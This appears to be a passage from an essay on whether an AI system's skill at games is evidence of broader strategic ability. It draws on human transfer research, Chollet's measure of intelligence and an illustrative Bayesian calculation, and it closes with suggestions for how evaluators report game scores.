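Even if training at games doesn't improve people's other thinking, and the same is true of AI systems, a system's game skill could still be a sign of broader ability, because a score can predict an ability that the training didn't cause. Sala and Gobet are confident that the training doesn't carry over, yet they also report that stronger chess players have somewhat higher general ability on average. If AI systems were like people in both respects, their game skill would be a weak sign of broader ability.

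Skill at a task can be a sign of another ability even if practising the task doesn't produce that ability. For example, a woman who runs for a bus without getting out of breath is probably fit, although running for that bus didn't make her fit. To work, the argument would need a further premise that rules out such cases.

### How strong is the first premise?

The first premise is well supported for short courses in a single game, where the effects were close to zero once the control group was active, but less so for long training. In an online review of research on human transfer, the blogger niplav concludes that far transfer occurs with a lot of effort, for instance in semester-long or year-long courses on decision-making. The gain on tests of general ability was about 0.3 SD. These courses taught decision-making directly, so they don't show that a year of chess would do the same. But developers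 can train a model on a game for far longer than any school trial lasted, and those trials can't rule out a benefit from that much practice.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, rejects the first premise from personal experience. He started chess at four and captained England's under-11 team. In *Far from being just a game, chess has always been a part of me* (2018), he wrote that the game "taught me how to think" and gave him skills he has used in every part of life. He can't know how he would have turned out without chess, and a boy that able might have learned to plan anyway. However, the school trials were too short to refute his claim.

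### Do AI systems learn games as people do?

Xie and colleagues trained a model on the game *Snake*, an idea they say came from cognitive science literature suggesting that play promotes transferable skills. Controlled studies of people give that suggestion little support, yet the model improved at some tasks outside games. This mismatch is a reason not to rely on the human evidence to predict either that an AI system's game skills will transfer or that they won't.

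*Training Humans and Machines* (2018) draws a more cautious parallel and calls transfer "a substantial obstacle" for both humans and machines. Machine-learning researchers ask whether the test examples are representative of the training examples, much as psychologists ask whether two skills have elements in common. A training experiment in *lmgame-Bench* fits this parallel. Models trained on Sokoban or *Tetris* got better at other games and at planning, but not at school mathematics or database questions. They also improved by at least 6% on a multi-step simulated shopping task.

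Common elements may therefore be a useful rough guide for machines too, but machines learn differently from people. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) uses research on human transfer to choose what to test. It cautions that this research can't determine what the results will be, because people don't learn by gradient updates, the small adjustments that training makes to a network's weights.

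Several experiments have compared people with language models, and people did better. Stevenson and three co-authors (2024) gave children, adults and the language models of the time puzzles such as "*a b* is to *a c* as *j k* is to what?" The children and adults could still solve them when the researchers replaced the letters with Greek ones or unfamiliar symbols, but the models could not. A Stanford team that included the psychologist McClelland taught people and language models the same new material. People applied what they had learned to new cases, while models that learned through further training mostly failed to. Models did better when the material was in the prompt.

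*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for games. The researchers recruited 32 people and, for each of three games, kept complete data from 9 to 12 players who had no recent experience of that game and played it at least 11 times. One game was Othello on a small board, where beginners tend to choose the move that flips the most discs, which often leaves them with few good moves later. Within about ten games, the typical player had begun to look further ahead. In Four in a Row, all 12 players chose the objectively best column more often in their last few games than in their first few.

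Guo and colleagues then had four kinds of language-model agent play 128 games of each type. The agents sometimes improved, but the gains were erratic and often disappeared. This shows that a model can play many games without learning from them as a person would. It doesn't show what training the model's weights on the game would do, because the agents learned from their own accumulated experience without such training.

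### Which way the differences cut

The second premise is therefore doubtful, but that alone doesn't make an AI system's game score more informative than a person's, and some of the differences between AI systems and people make it less informative.

The largest difference between human and AI players is the amount of practice. According to Mitchell's *Rewards for Robots*, the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from about five million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need nearly 1,400 years to match that. A human champion has to learn from far fewer games, relying on general abilities she already had, so her success is better evidence of those abilities. People have often overlooked this difference. In 1997 the journalist George Johnson wrote that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. When AlphaGo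 beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later, it still couldn't do anything except play Go.

Another difference is that a language model uses the same weights for every task, and training on one task can change all of them, which makes broad gains more plausible. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues report that a model trained on 363 office tasks improved by 5.8 percentage points on a programming benchmark, although none of the tasks involved programming. After the training, it was nearly twice as likely to run a formal test of its code. Checking one's work is useful in both office work and programming, so this too may be a case of common elements. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and their experiment did not isolate which feature of the tasks helped.

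Because a model uses the same weights for different tasks, training it on a game can also damage its other abilities. The model that imitated chess conversations, for example, got slightly worse at reading. An evaluator therefore can't assume that other abilities have improved or declined without testing them.

A language model can also write down lessons from a game and read them before its next task. This should help, because *transfer learning in humans*, a forum version of niplav's review, lists talking about one's strategies among the most promising ways to achieve far transfer. But the lesson has to be general. Feng and colleagues give the example "King usually wins, so bet", which is useful only in poker. The model also has to apply the lesson. Guo and colleagues' agents often wrote down sound principles, such as keeping their options open, and then chose moves that didn't follow them,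 so a good explanation of strategy is weak evidence that a model can use it.

A language model's training text may include the game used to test it, such as thousands of published chess games. These could help the model win without much reasoning, which makes its score less informative. But the same text includes books on bargaining and war, so the model may have strategic ability that it didn't learn from games. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that general reasoning in AI has so far come only from training that includes language, and that programs trained only on games lack it. If that is right, training on language is much stronger evidence of a system's breadth than a win at Go.

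### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why the same skill can mean different things in a person and a program. He defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. Developers can instead give a program the skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice.

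Chollet imagines a program with a table that lists a vast number of situations in a video game and a good action for each. When a new situation comes up, the program uses the action for the most similar one in the table. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, but it would have learned almost nothing useful elsewhere.

His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program for the team battle game *Dota 2*. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

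Chollet therefore wants evaluators to consider a system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the test departs from anything the system or its developers could have prepared for. For example, suppose two systems with similar knowledge both reach a 60% win rate at a new game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. They are equally skilled at the game, but the first is more intelligent by his definition.

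One objection is that a user may care only about skill. A company that needs a negotiator may not mind that the system needed a million practice negotiations. Chollet accepts this when the task is fixed and is all the user wants. But real negotiations change, and a skill learned this way may fail when the other side tries something new. A developer could respond by training the system in thousands of skills, and it might then be broadly useful even if it learned slowly.

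*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, is favorable to Chollet's definition but expresses doubt that it covers everything people mean by intelligence. The definition may leave out strategic ability, for example. A retired diplomat may be slow to learn a new card game and still give excellent advice about a treaty, because she has seen many treaties fail.

A language model's experience with a game is also hard to measure. A model that was trained on a thousand poker books but has never played is neither a beginner nor a practised player, and there is no obvious way to convert pages into practice games.

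Chollet writes that we can safely assume that someone who plays chess at a high level is intelligent. This is reasonable when comparing a person with a chess program, since almost everyone can learn many different things, but it is too strong for comparing one chess player with another. By the earlier estimate, a player two standard deviations better at chess than the average player still has a 31% chance of being below the average player in general ability.

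Chollet judged in 2019 that systems of this kind generalize only to situations close to their training data. That judgment looks dated now that language models can read the rules of a newly invented game and play it, as they did in the GENSTRAT tournament. His distinction is still useful, because success at unfamiliar tasks is much closer to the evidence he asked for than a win at chess is.

### The same win rate from three systems

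Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change an estimate. It uses odds, so a probability of 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the system has the ability ÷ chance of the result if it doesn't)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the result tells the evaluator nothing.

Suppose three systems each win 80% of their games against strong club players at a board game of bluffing and alliances. The first is a specialist program, the second is a language model trained on the game, and the third is the same model without that training. For simplicity, a system has broad strategic ability if it beats experienced professionals at most of a varied set of negotiations, auctions and similar tasks, and lacks it otherwise. All the numbers are invented.

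| System | Estimate before | Chance of this win rate with broad ability | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist program | 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Language model trained on the game | 20% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Language model never trained on it | 20% | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |

For the last system, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 71%.

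A good result is informative when a system without the ability would rarely achieve it. Winning therefore doesn't change our estimate of the specialist's broader ability, because its developers would have kept training it until it won, whatever else it could do. The estimate for the language model trained on the game rises only a little, because such training lets many narrow models win too. The estimate for the language model not trained on the game rises a lot, because a narrow model would rarely win without that training, although even a broadly able one would fail half the time.

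The evaluator may not be sure that the third model never trained on the game. If there is a 30% chance that it did, and this chance is the same whether or not the model has broad ability, the likelihoods become weighted averages of the last two rows:

- with broad ability: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 90% = 62%
- without it: 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%

The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.9, and the final estimate falls from 71% to 42%. In practice, exposure is also a matter of degree. Marosi and Antal withheld training on a skill, but their chess models still learned much of it from the rest of the games.

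### What to report beside a game score

A reader of a game score needs to know how easily a system without broad ability could have achieved it. An evaluator can help by reporting five other things:

- Training exposure: how much the model practised the game, and whether its training text probably included game records or strategy guides. If the evaluator doesn't know, the report should say so, since a modest chance of hidden training can change the estimate a great deal.
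- Results under changed rules. A steep fall suggests that the model relied on familiar patterns. The new version may simply be harder, so people who know the original game should play both versions for comparison.
- Results on several games that nobody had published when the model was trained, including how its play changes between the first game and the hundredth. This measures the speed of learning that Chollet cares about.
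- Results against human opponents who have had time to study the system's play. OpenAI Five's weaknesses came out this way. Programs trained to attack a system can find others, as they did with KataGo.
- An outside criterion, meaning performance on the task that the user actually cares about, such as the terms a model obtains in real contracts.

The unfamiliar games should differ from each other. In the invented example, an independent second win would raise the estimate from 71% to 96%. If winning both games depends mainly on reading a rulebook carefully, the second win would raise it much less.

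The outside criterion is the most valuable of the five because it answers the user's question directly. For example, *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) showed models one solved game puzzle before asking them to reason about real-world images. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.89 percentage points on problems about satisfying constraints, but fell by 1.34 points overall. Someone looking only at the constraint problems would have concluded that the game examples helped in general. When a realistic trial is too slow or too risky, the other four items are the best substitute.

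### When a model plays badly

A model's poor play at a game also doesn't show that it would be a poor strategist elsewhere. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that people can't match the best chess programs, yet they can learn and solve a far wider range of problems than a narrow program like Deep Blue. Ranking people and Deep Blue by their chess would therefore put their general abilities in the wrong order.

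With the invented numbers, a failure is more informative if the language model has trained on the game. If a model that never trained on it falls short of the 80% win rate, the estimate of its broad ability drops from 20% to 12%. If a trained model falls short, the estimate drops to 6%, because an able model should usually win after training.

A model may also lose for reasons that have little to do with strategy. In Four in a Row, Guo and colleagues' agents sometimes mentioned the need to block the opponent but then miscalculated where their piece would land. Negotiation doesn't require that calculation. Other models lose because they write their moves in the wrong format or can't read the board from a picture.

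An evaluator should first check that the model can describe the position, list the legal moves and answer in the required form. The evaluator should then let it practise, since a little training may be enough to fix poor play. If the model still plays badly at many different games, including ones that depend on predicting an opponent, weak strategy becomes the more likely explanation.
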